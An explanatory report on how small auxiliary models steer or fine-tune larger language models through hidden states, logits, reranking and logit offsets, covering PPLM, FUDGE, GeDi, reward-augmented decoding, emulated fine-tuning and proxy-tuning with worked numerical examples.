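# Using small auxiliary models to guide larger language models: when a weak model can steer a strong one and when richer representations are needed

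## How text is generated and where a small model can intervene

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The biggest have trillions of adjustable numbers, which makes them expensive to train and run. Since at least 2019, researchers have looked for ways to influence such a model with a much smaller one, such as a classifier that recognises a cheerful tone or a checker that scores answers for correctness. The small model steers the large model's output or picks from text the large model has already written, without having to write anything itself.

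In this report, the *generator* is the large model being steered, and a *guide* is any smaller model that influences it. A small model can learn to recognize some qualities of a text from the words alone. It may be able to detect others only from the numbers the generator computes as it writes. Factual accuracy is the hard case. A guide that could flag likely errors would help reduce the falsehoods that a generator states without any sign of doubt, but it isn't obvious how a model that stores far fewer facts could recognize those errors.

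### From a prompt to the next word

The answer to the question "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" is Astana, but Almaty, the largest city and the capital until 1997, is a plausible wrong answer. Software first splits the question into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes every token's list and mixes in information from the tokens before it, so the list for "Kazakhstan" comes to reflect that the question is about its capital. A token's list at a given layer is its *hidden state*, and the way the model encodes information in hidden states is its *representation*. Each layer's computation depends on the model's *parameters*, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

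*Kimi K3*, a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one of the largest downloadable models, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers, hidden states of 7,168 numbers each, and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

After the last layer, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. That score is the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the step as

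P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose the generator has got as far as "The capital of Kazakhstan is", and only three continuations have logits worth counting. (The logits here are invented, each city counts as a single token, and Nur-Sultan is the name Astana bore from 2019 to 2022.)

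| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 after a guide adds 1 to Astana's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almaty | 3.0 | 59% | 73% | 37% |
| Astana | 2.5 | 36% | 27% | 60% |
| Nur-Sultan | 0.5 | 5% | under 1% | 3% |

At the ordinary temperature of 1, this generator names Almaty 59% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes this error more frequent, because it concentrates probability on the token that was already most likely. Always taking the top token (*greedy* decoding) gives the wrong answer every time. After picking a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

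Choosing a token discards much of the information in the model's hidden state. A hidden state in Kimi K3 holds thousands of numbers, while a single choice among 160,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. When the model writes "Almaty", the text doesn't show that "Astana" was a close second.

Developers set the parameters in stages. In *pretraining*, they have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. The model gets most of its vocabulary, grammar and factual knowledge from this stage. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on much less text, that shapes behaviour such as following instructions, declining some requests and solving problems in a certain style. It can include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring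 answers more likely. This later training can be substantial. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the pretrained and tuned K3 with much more later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

### Where a guide can act

In the Kazakhstan example, a guide can first intervene while the generator is still processing the question. It can read the hidden state at some layer and change it by shifting its numbers in a direction that makes a desired quality more likely in the following text. A classifier with about 5,000 parameters steered the language model GPT-2 this way in Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019).

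The next place a guide can intervene is the logits. In the last column of the table, a guide has added 1 to Astana's logit, which is enough to reverse the order of the two cities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys many versions of this idea. Some multiply the generator's probabilities by those of another model. Others score only the generator's few most likely next tokens, which saves a lot of computation. The arithmetic works the same way whether or not the guide is right. A guide can make a text more cheerful by favouring cheerful words, without any knowledge of Central Asia, but a guide that favours Astana over Almaty needs some source for that preference.

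How far did the nudge move the generator? The standard measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it). For a new distribution Q and an original distribution P it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ Q(i) · ln(Q(i) / P(i))

With the table's figures, the divergence is 0.37 · ln(0.37/0.59) + 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.36) + 0.03 · ln(0.03/0.05), or about 0.12. Two identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If the guide adds 5 instead of 1, Astana's probability rises to 99% and the divergence to 0.95. Swapping Q and P generally gives a different number. A large divergence is a warning sign because the generator's probabilities keep the text fluent. A guide that overrides them far enough can ruin the prose while improving its own score.

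A guide can also act after the generator has finished. The generator writes several answers, the guide scores each one, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. With a 36% chance of Astana on each try, five tries include the right answer at least once about 89% of the time. A majority vote among the five would usually pick Almaty, so getting the right answer depends on whether the guide scores Astana above the wrong answers.

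A guide can also help decide whether to answer at all, instead of changing the wording. It uses the question, alone or with a draft answer, to estimate the chance that the generator is right. If the estimate is low, the software can withhold the answer, attach a warning, search for a source, or send the question to a different model.

For guides that produce such estimates, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the chance that the guide scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a guide gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the guide ranks five properly. In the sixth, it scores the wrong answer 0.6 and the correct one 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair. The AUROC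 depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten would leave it at 83%, although the guide would then give every correct answer less than a 10% chance of being correct. So a good AUROC is not enough to decide where to set the cutoff for withholding an answer.

These interventions all happen while the generator is in use. A guide can also act earlier, during training, by choosing the documents the generator learns from, labelling examples for it, or supplying the score in reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a case in which a 125-million-parameter model filtered pretraining text for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

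When the guide supplies the score, or *reward*, the KL divergence returns as a brake. The usual goal, which both Welleck and colleagues and Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, write out, is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Suppose a guide gives a reward of 1 for "Astana" and 0 for anything else, and set β to 1. The untouched generator scores 0.36 − 0, or 0.36. A generator that says Astana 60% of the time scores 0.60 − 0.12, or 0.48. One that says it 99% of the time manages only 0.99 − 0.95, or 0.04. The 60% version is in fact the best possible. Welleck and colleagues give the general solution, in which the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For a one-token answer that is exactly what adding 1 to the logit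 did. Training on a guide's reward and nudging the logits during writing can therefore aim at the same distribution. They differ in who pays for what: training costs a lot once and changes the parameters, while nudging leaves the parameters alone and costs a little on every token.

### What access each method needs

| Where the guide acts | What it needs from the generator |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden state | The weights, or a provider that runs the guide inside its own system |
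| Next-token scores | The logits at every step and some way to alter the choice of token |
| Finished answers | Text only |
| Decision to answer | Text only, unless the guide also uses logits or hidden states |
| Training data or rewards | The ability to train the generator, through its weights or a provider's tuning service |

Most people use the strongest models through an API, which lets them send and receive text, but logits are much harder to get. Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities on request, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A guide can use log probabilities in place of logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token, and that constant cancels in the softmax. Even when a guide can read these numbers, its ability to change them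 is limited. Some APIs accept a fixed bonus or penalty for particular words, but a guide that responds to the text as it is generated would need a new request for about every token.

Access to next-token distributions seems to be declining. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that providers increasingly withheld them, partly for security. More recent evidence is anecdotal. A user in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* got no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had supplied them.

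Open-weight models are a large exception. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and deploy it independently. Anyone with the weights can use every option in the table if they can afford hardware for a model of that size.

### Three meanings of "small"

A guide can be small because it has few parameters, stores little knowledge, or takes little computing to run. These properties tend to occur together, but a guide can have one without the others, and this affects what it can do.

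A model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a guide with 1 billion parameters can store 250 to 500 megabytes of facts, and a model the size of Kimi K3 can store about a terabyte. Li argues that better training methods don't help much, because a fact such as the year a contest began can't be derived from anything else the model has learned. Reasoning, parsing and following instructions are procedures, which a better model can pack into less space. By the estimate Li cites, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on reasoning tasks. A modern small guide might therefore be quite good at checking a derivation but poor at checking a date. Models of every size store facts that appear often in their training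 text, but small models run out of room sooner as the facts get rarer, so a small guide may well get Kazakhstan's capital right and still be useless on the founding year of a provincial museum.

A model can also take far less compute to run than its factual knowledge would suggest. Kimi K3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for each token. It activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, a little under 4%. Li found that in models of this design, the total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the active number does.

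A guide with few parameters can still use a lot of compute, because compute grows roughly with active parameters times tokens. A 1-billion-parameter guide that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it scores a 50-token answer uses about as much compute as Kimi K3 used to write the answer. A guide that chooses among sixteen answers may use very little compute itself, but the generator still has to write all sixteen.

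Some guides can be very small because they use the generator's own representations. The guide that Zhu and colleagues use has only 4 million parameters, while the generators it steers have between 3 and 8 billion. Its input is the generator's hidden state, so the generator has already processed the text. This guide is among the smallest in both parameter count and added computation. It could be described as a small model steering a large one, or as a small attachment that lets the large model's own representations steer it, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. Because the guide relies on those representations, its success can't show what a small model could have recognised from the text alone.

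### Why anyone wants a small guide

The ordinary reason is money. Fine-tuning a very large model takes expensive hardware and, often, expensive data, and the developer may have to repeat it when a new version comes out. Training a small guide costs far less, and if it works on text alone, it can serve several generators. Wang and colleagues list many systems of this sort, from filters of 22 million parameters that screen prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model that checks the input and output of one with 70 billion. (Their list also has a safety filter of 27 billion parameters. "Small" is always relative to the generator.)

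The other reason concerns how people will supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) calls these people "weak supervisors", where *weak* means less capable at the task. A weaker model is usually, but not always, a smaller one. Nobody could test such supervision directly on systems far beyond human ability, so OpenAI proposed a substitute experiment in which a small model takes the human's place and supervises a large one, for example by supplying the imperfect labels used to train it.

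Someone who only wants to save money can use any guide that works, including one that relies on the generator's hidden states, and can switch to a bigger guide if the small one falls short. Oversight allows less freedom because, by assumption, no more capable supervisor is available, and a guide that gets all its information from inside the generator depends on the model it is supposed to check.

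## Why recognising a quality can be easier than producing it

Many people who couldn't write a decent film review can easily tell whether one is favourable. Small guides are used in the hope that something similar holds for language models. Uber argued in 2019 that recognising positivity is easier than being positive, and that recognising political speech is easier than writing it. How far this holds depends on the quality being recognised and on the guide's input.

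### The argument from Bayes' rule

Let *x* stand for a text and *a* for a quality it may have, such as a positive tone. The argument goes like this:

1. A generator supplies p(x), the probability of each text. Fluent text gets a high probability and gibberish gets almost none.
2. A guide supplies p(a|x), the probability that a given text x has quality a. Researchers call such a guide an *attribute model*. It has to read, but it never has to write.
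3. Bayes' rule combines the two: p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) · p(x). The left side is the distribution of texts that have the quality. The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.
4. So a generator that ignores the quality and a guide that can't write can together produce fluent text with the quality.

Suppose the generator has written "The food is" and only three next words are worth counting. (The numbers are invented.)

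| Next word | Generator's probability | Guide's probability of a positive text | Product | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| awful | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| filling | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.55 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.35 |

The most likely word is now "filling", although the guide scores "delicious" much higher, because the result also depends on the generator's probability for each word. This is also why the guide doesn't need to model grammar. It might give "deliciousness" a score of 0.95 too, but the generator gives that word almost no probability after "The food is", so the product of the two numbers stays close to zero.

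The three products add up to 0.275, the chance that this generator would produce a positive text without guidance. One could therefore skip the multiplication, let the generator write unguided, and discard texts until the guide accepts one. This would take fewer than four tries on average here, but a million for a quality that one text in a million has, which is why Uber wanted the guide to act while the generator was still writing.

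Acting early changes the guide's job. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write the rule for a single token as

p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(a | x₁…xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

where p(a | x₁…xᵢ) is the probability that the *finished* text will have the quality, given only its first i tokens. The 0.05 in the table is a forecast of this kind. "The food is awful" could still turn into a rave about something else.

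Bayes' rule holds whether p(a|x) is easy or practically impossible to compute. It leaves the guide to handle everything difficult about the quality. The second premise is therefore an empirical claim that has to be checked separately for each quality.

### Plug and Play Language Models

The best-known early test came from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). The generator was a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which could only continue a text and was roughly 8,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. The method, PPLM, changed GPT-2's hidden states during writing but left its weights alone.

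For each new token, PPLM first runs GPT-2 on the text so far, and the attribute model computes p(a|x) from the result. PPLM then works backwards through both models to find the *gradient*, which measures how much a tiny change in each of GPT-2's *keys and values* would raise or lower log p(a|x). Keys and values are the numbers in each layer through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. PPLM moves them a small step in the direction that raises log p(a|x) and repeats the step three to ten times. It then runs GPT-2 forward again from the altered numbers and samples the next token from the ten most likely.

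Two constraints help keep the text fluent. Each step also reduces the KL divergence between the altered and the original next-token probabilities, and the final probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of the two, with most of the weight on the altered ones. Without such constraints, Uber reported, a push towards positivity can produce "great great great great great". Too strong a push can ruin the text even with them. Dathathri and colleagues asked for text about science that began with "The potato". At moderate settings they got paragraphs about researchers and genes, and at the highest setting they got a page of almost nothing but the word "experiment".

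The simplest guides in "Plug and Play Language Models" had no trained parameters. Each was a list of words for one topic, and its score was the total probability that GPT-2 assigned to those words as the next token. The list for space had 18 words, including "planet" and "meteor". For sentiment, the researchers trained a single-layer classifier on film reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive. It had 1,025 parameters per grade, just over 5,000 in all.

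Human raters compared four versions. In two of them the guide also chose among ten samples. Fluency is scored from 1 to 5.

| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic task | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Guide chooses among samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Guide changes hidden states | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
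| Guide does both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Choosing among finished samples did little to control topic, because GPT-2 rarely produced one on the right topic. For sentiment, choosing worked slightly better than changing the hidden states and did not make the prose worse, whereas changing the hidden states alone lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Topic results also varied widely around their average, from 27% for military texts to 69% for politics.

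In the most quoted result, Dathathri and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 away from toxic language, and the share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Those samples all began with adversarial triggers, odd strings of text that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist output. With three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the rate fell from 10% to 6% for the first and from 12% to 4% for the second, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

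*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later tested PPLM with a larger GPT-2 on 1,000 everyday prompts and found almost no benefit. At least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 52.0% of prompts without the guide and 51.8% with it. One possible explanation for the gap between this result and the earlier drop to 4.6% is that a trigger depends on a delicate fit with GPT-2's internal numbers, which almost any disturbance might spoil. In any case, the earlier drop is evidence about a particular attack rather than a general rate of detoxification.

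### Judging unfinished text without gradients

PPLM was slow and needed access to the generator's internals. Later methods also used Bayes' rule, but they applied it by multiplying next-token probabilities, as in the restaurant table, instead of using gradients to change the hidden states.

FUDGE does this with a small separate network that reads the raw text. To train it, Yang and Klein took texts whose final quality they knew, cut each one off at every possible point, and gave every fragment the label of the finished text. The network thus learned to predict from a fragment how the finished text would be labelled. As the generator writes, FUDGE scores its 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies their probabilities by these scores, and rescales the results. One test was to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". The steered GPT-2 wrote "That's pretty clear". The word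 "pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", but it placed "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable, as the metre required. In a head-to-head comparison, raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE wrote its 420 samples in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a 345-million-parameter language model as the guide. The guide can write in two modes, such as positive and negative, and GeDi compares how likely each word is in each mode. If "delicious" has a probability of 0.04 in positive mode and 0.01 in negative mode, and the modes started out equally likely, then from this word alone the odds that the text is positive are 4 to 1, or 80%. The full method combines this evidence from all the words so far. Two runs of the guide are enough to score the entire vocabulary, so steering a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2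 took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.1 seconds for PPLM and 0.06 for the unsteered generator.

GeDi's guide can also write, which allows an unusually direct test of whether judging is easier than writing. Krause and colleagues trained it on film reviews and gave it the openings of book chapters to continue in a positive tone. When the guide wrote the continuations, raters thought 61% resembled film reviews. When it steered the larger GPT-2 instead, only 2% did, and the text was also more positive (3.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 when the guide wrote and 3.18 for the unsteered GPT-2). The difference arises because the guide steers by comparing its positive and negative modes. A word like "cinematic" is common in both kinds of review, so it cancels out and mostly the tone is left. The guide could therefore recognise a positive tone in fiction even though its own continuations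 mostly resembled reviews. The test is small, with two ratings on each of 50 prompts per version, but the gap is very large.

Many methods give the guide more weight than Bayes' rule does. GeDi, for example, raises the guide's probability to a power greater than 1. In the restaurant example, squaring it would raise "delicious" from 35% to 54% and cut "awful" to about 1%. The result is more strongly positive, but it is no longer the distribution of positive texts that the generator would have written. Yang and Klein decided against the extra weight for this reason.

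The forecast is a weak point because the right value of p(a | x₁…xᵢ) is an average over every way the generator might continue. With only ten plausible tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ continuations of 20 tokens, and a neural-network guide would have to read them all. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) instead forecasts with a simple classifier and a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model. The average can then be computed exactly, but over the hidden Markov model's continuations, which only approximate the generator's.

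The more common shortcut is to train a guide on complete texts and hope that it also works on fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) shows that it may not, because this training does not determine how the guide scores a fragment. Training on fragments that carry the finished text's label, as FUDGE does, solves this in theory, given enough data and a flexible enough guide.

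It isn't settled what a fragment's score should mean. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a fragment by its best possible completion instead of its average one. For "The food is awful" the two scores would differ widely. Most continuations are complaints, but when Uber used PPLM to generate a positive one, the text went on to praise the music and then a rock musical. Scoring by the average matches Bayes' rule, while scoring by the best completion makes sense if the guide will still be there to steer towards it.

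### What the tiny classifier borrowed

A classifier with only 5,000 parameters steered the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, but its input was the average of GPT-2's own final hidden states, so the full model had already processed the text. Uber's researchers said that recognition is especially easy on top of a pretrained model's representations, and modern probes rely on the same fact. The word lists relied on GPT-2 even more. In one sample on the topic of science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any word on the list did. Nothing in the list connects philosophers with science, so the connection must have come from GPT-2.

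PPLM's results are therefore good evidence that GPT-2's hidden states contain topic and sentiment in an easily readable form. Testing what a small model can recognise by itself requires a guide that takes plain text as input.

FUDGE's guides steered GPT-2 better than PPLM's classifiers, which borrow GPT-2's own representation, when the task was to complete a couplet. Yang and Klein required the second line to have correct metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and PPLM never did. (Shakespeare scored 45%, but only because the automatic checker rejected his looser rhymes and archaic pronunciations.) PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that the information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last layer. That seems plausible, since the last layer is used to predict the next token, and a token's sound rarely matters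 for that. The comparison isn't clean, because PPLM's classifiers were also shallower and read only that layer. Still, a bigger model's representation is not automatically better for recognising a quality.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to steer Meta's LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters, away from toxic text. They trained the GPT-2 on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. Their method adds a multiple of the guide's score to each candidate token's logit. With the multiple set to 100, a difference of 0.01 in the score changes the logit by 1. At that setting, the share of everyday prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 21.5% to 8.1% for the largest LLaMA. The method used about 3% more computation, and the text became slightly less fluent by an automatic measure.

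This guide was more than 500 times smaller than LLaMA and used a representation learned in its own pretraining rather than LLaMA's. It worked better on a model from its own family. At the same setting, the toxicity rate for a larger GPT-2 fell from 25.7% to 0.5%. Deng and Raffel suggest that LLaMA's different way of splitting text into tokens may have distorted the guide's scores. If so, the weaker result on LLaMA has little to do with toxicity being harder to recognise in a stronger model's writing.

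Perspective, an automatic classifier, measured toxicity in these tests and in the retest of PPLM on everyday prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that such classifiers rely partly on spurious features of the text. A guide trained on similar data may learn to rely on the same features, and its scores would then overstate how well it works. Liu and colleagues added human raters for this reason. The original PPLM and GeDi experiments had also used human raters to judge toxicity, and the raters found GeDi's text less toxic than GPT-2's.

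### Which qualities need knowledge

Topic is the least demanding quality for a guide because it depends largely on vocabulary, though vocabulary alone isn't quite enough. When Yang and Klein raised the logits of the words on a topic list, the generator often repeated those words, and its fluency rating fell to 2.5 out of 5. The guide, or the generator it relies on, also has to connect each word with others close to it in meaning. Language models of modest size learn these connections from ordinary text. After training on four news topics, GeDi's guide could steer towards others, such as "climate" and "cars", given only the topic word.

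Sentiment depends more on how words combine, but what a classifier learns about it still applies across subjects. A classifier trained only on film reviews could push a text about a potato in a positive direction. Where guides worked poorly, the obstacle seems to have been the opening of the text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GeDi produced positive continuations 86% of the time after neutral openings and 27% of the time after negative ones. The guide was the same in both cases, but after a negative opening the generator's likely next words included few positive ones for the guide to promote.

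Recognising toxicity requires some knowledge of the social world. Liu and colleagues give the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which "her" leads to a much more toxic continuation than "his". Neither pronoun is offensive, so a list of slurs would miss the difference. A language model can learn it because its training text includes many sentences about people grabbing things. Insults that depend on local history or a recent event would presumably be harder for a small guide to recognise, and averages over thousands of prompts reveal little about such cases.

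The gap between recognising and producing these qualities also matters somewhat less in practice now, because generators have become better at producing them on request. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compared FUDGE and similar guided methods with prompting instruction-tuned models. The best prompts beat every guided method on toxicity and sentiment, and came close to human writers. Guides are still used where a prompt isn't enough. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats classifier guidance as a current family of methods. Its examples include defences against users who try to persuade a model to ignore its safety training, and a guide for writing code that is a program which analyses the code without running it, rather than a neural network.

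Truth is an exception, and none of the experiments with PPLM, FUDGE or GeDi tested it. Krause and colleagues mention misinformation as a possible future use, given the right training data, and suggest that their approach might work for any attribute that a guide can classify accurately. Truth is hard to classify accurately because a false sentence can match a true one in topic, tone and grammar, as "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" matches "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana". The two sentences are identical until the last word, and judging that word requires knowing which city is the capital, which general familiarity with language doesn't provide.

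A guide that steers toward a quality other than accuracy can make false claims more convincing. One of PPLM's science samples reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found potatoes to be more toxic when grown on genetically engineered wheat and corn, though potatoes don't grow on wheat. The passage still met the guide's standard because it was fluent and clearly about science, and the invented researchers made the false claim sound more authoritative.

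Recognising an error can be much easier than avoiding it when the text itself contains the evidence. A worked solution to a mathematics problem lays out the steps that a verifier needs to check, and a text that contradicts itself contains both conflicting claims. This advantage almost disappears for an isolated fact. A guide that can reject "Almaty" as the capital of Kazakhstan because the capital is Astana could have answered the question itself. Without that knowledge, it needs evidence from another source, such as a document, a pattern in the kinds of question the generator gets wrong, or the generator's hidden states, which may represent the right answer almost as strongly as the wrong one.

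## Adding a small model's learned behaviour to a large model's knowledge

A language model that has only been pretrained can fail to answer a question even when it has learned the answer. It was trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question, or with a date when the user wanted a place. Fine-tuning corrects this, but takes far more compute for a large model than for a small one. Researchers can instead fine-tune only a small model, measure how the tuning changed its logits, and add the same change to the logits of a large untuned model. The small model doesn't need to distinguish true answers from false ones, because its logit changes only steer the large model towards answering the question, and the facts come from the large model.

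The change that tuning makes to the small model's logits is called the *logit offset*. In 2021, DExperts controlled toxicity and sentiment by adding the logits of an "expert", a small model tuned on text with the desired quality, and subtracting those of an "anti-expert", a small model tuned on text with the opposite quality. Later methods mostly use the small model from before tuning as the anti-expert, so the offset contains whatever the tuning changed.

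### The reward implied by fine-tuning

Why should a difference measured in one model be of any use in another? Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, start from the KL-penalised goal of reinforcement learning and its known solution. For an answer y to a prompt x, with reward r, that solution is

tuned(y|x) = untuned(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

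Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Developers normally start with a reward and use training to approach the tuned model. The equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β · log(tuned(y|x) / untuned(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how answers rank. The remaining term, the logarithm of the tuned model's probability divided by the untuned model's, is the reward implied by the tuning. An answer has a high implied reward if tuning made it more likely. This works for any tuned model, including one whose developers only showed it examples and never computed a reward.

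So far this is bookkeeping. Multiplying the untuned model's probabilities by tuned/untuned simply gives back the tuned model. The real step is to take the implied reward from a small pair of models and apply it to a large untuned one (with β set to 1):

combined(y|x) ∝ large untuned(y|x) · small tuned(y|x) / small untuned(y|x)

If the large model ought to maximise the same reward that the small one learned, this is exactly the distribution that ideal fine-tuning of the large model would reach. For a single token, the multiplication becomes an addition of logits:

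combined logit = large untuned + α · (small tuned − small untuned)

The strength α is 1 in the derivation. A higher value exaggerates whatever the small model learned.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris in 1955 and moved to New York as a child. Suppose that only three next tokens matter. (The numbers are invented.)

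| Next token | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Tuned / untuned | Combined, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 2.33 | 0.83 |
| New York | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.12 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The large model's most likely token is the year, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model favours a city, but the wrong one. Together they give Paris a probability of 83%. Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for both cities by almost the same factor, so the offset has almost no effect on the choice between them and mainly removes the year.

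The result depends on that near-equality, which nothing guarantees. If the small untuned model had given New York 0.03 and the year 0.82, tuning would have multiplied New York's probability by 20, and New York would have won with 54%. Ratios are least reliable for tokens with a very low untuned probability, because a small error in that probability changes the ratio a lot. Mitchell and colleagues switched off part of the reweighting for tokens to which the small tuned model gave a low probability. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at the mildest setting and rose to about 0.35 at the stricter ones, so the precaution hardly seems worthwhile.

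The token-by-token version is also only an approximation. For whole answers, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is impossible to compute in practice, so the software rescales the probabilities at each token instead. This would be exact if the generator were the small untuned model itself. The small tuned model's probability for a token reflects how well the text is likely to turn out if the small model writes the rest, but here the large model writes it. Suppose the token-by-token version gives two openings 50% each. The large model tends to continue the first in ways that tuning made twice as likely on average, and the second in ways that tuning made half as likely. The exact formula would give the openings 80% and 20%.

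### Which stage of training supplies the facts

Mitchell and colleagues used their method, *emulated fine-tuning*, mainly as a research tool. The formula has separate terms for pretraining and tuning, so they could take each term from a model of a different size and see what changed. They tested three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon), using small models with 7 billion parameters and large untuned models with 65 to 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged how satisfied a critical user would be with the answers and checked them for factual errors.

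Combining small-scale tuning with large-scale pretraining closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. The improvement in helpfulness was smaller. The reverse combination, large-scale tuning with small-scale pretraining, mainly improved helpfulness. The birthplace example relies on this pattern, in which facts come mostly from pretraining and the way the model answers comes mostly from tuning.

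GPT-4 was an imperfect judge, though. On 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any factual error. Mitchell and colleagues rechecked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. At that rate, GPT-4 would have mislabelled about 9% of the answers, even if both were right whenever they agreed. The broad pattern probably holds despite these errors, since it is an average over three model families and two sets of prompts.

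Offsets can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then blended their implied rewards in varying proportions. This let them choose the balance during generation, whereas ordinary fine-tuning fixes it in advance. The blend gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with a 70-billion-parameter generator than with a 7-billion-parameter one.

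### Proxy-tuning, task by task

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to standard tests in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Alisa Liu had also led the work on DExperts. They used a 7-billion-parameter guide throughout and tuned it in several ways. All figures are percentages, and the generator in the last three columns is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Guide tuned for | Test | Guide alone | Untuned 70B | 70B with offset | 70B tuned directly |
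| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Chat | Arithmetic word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Chat | Toxic responses (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Chat | TruthfulQA, written answers that are true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
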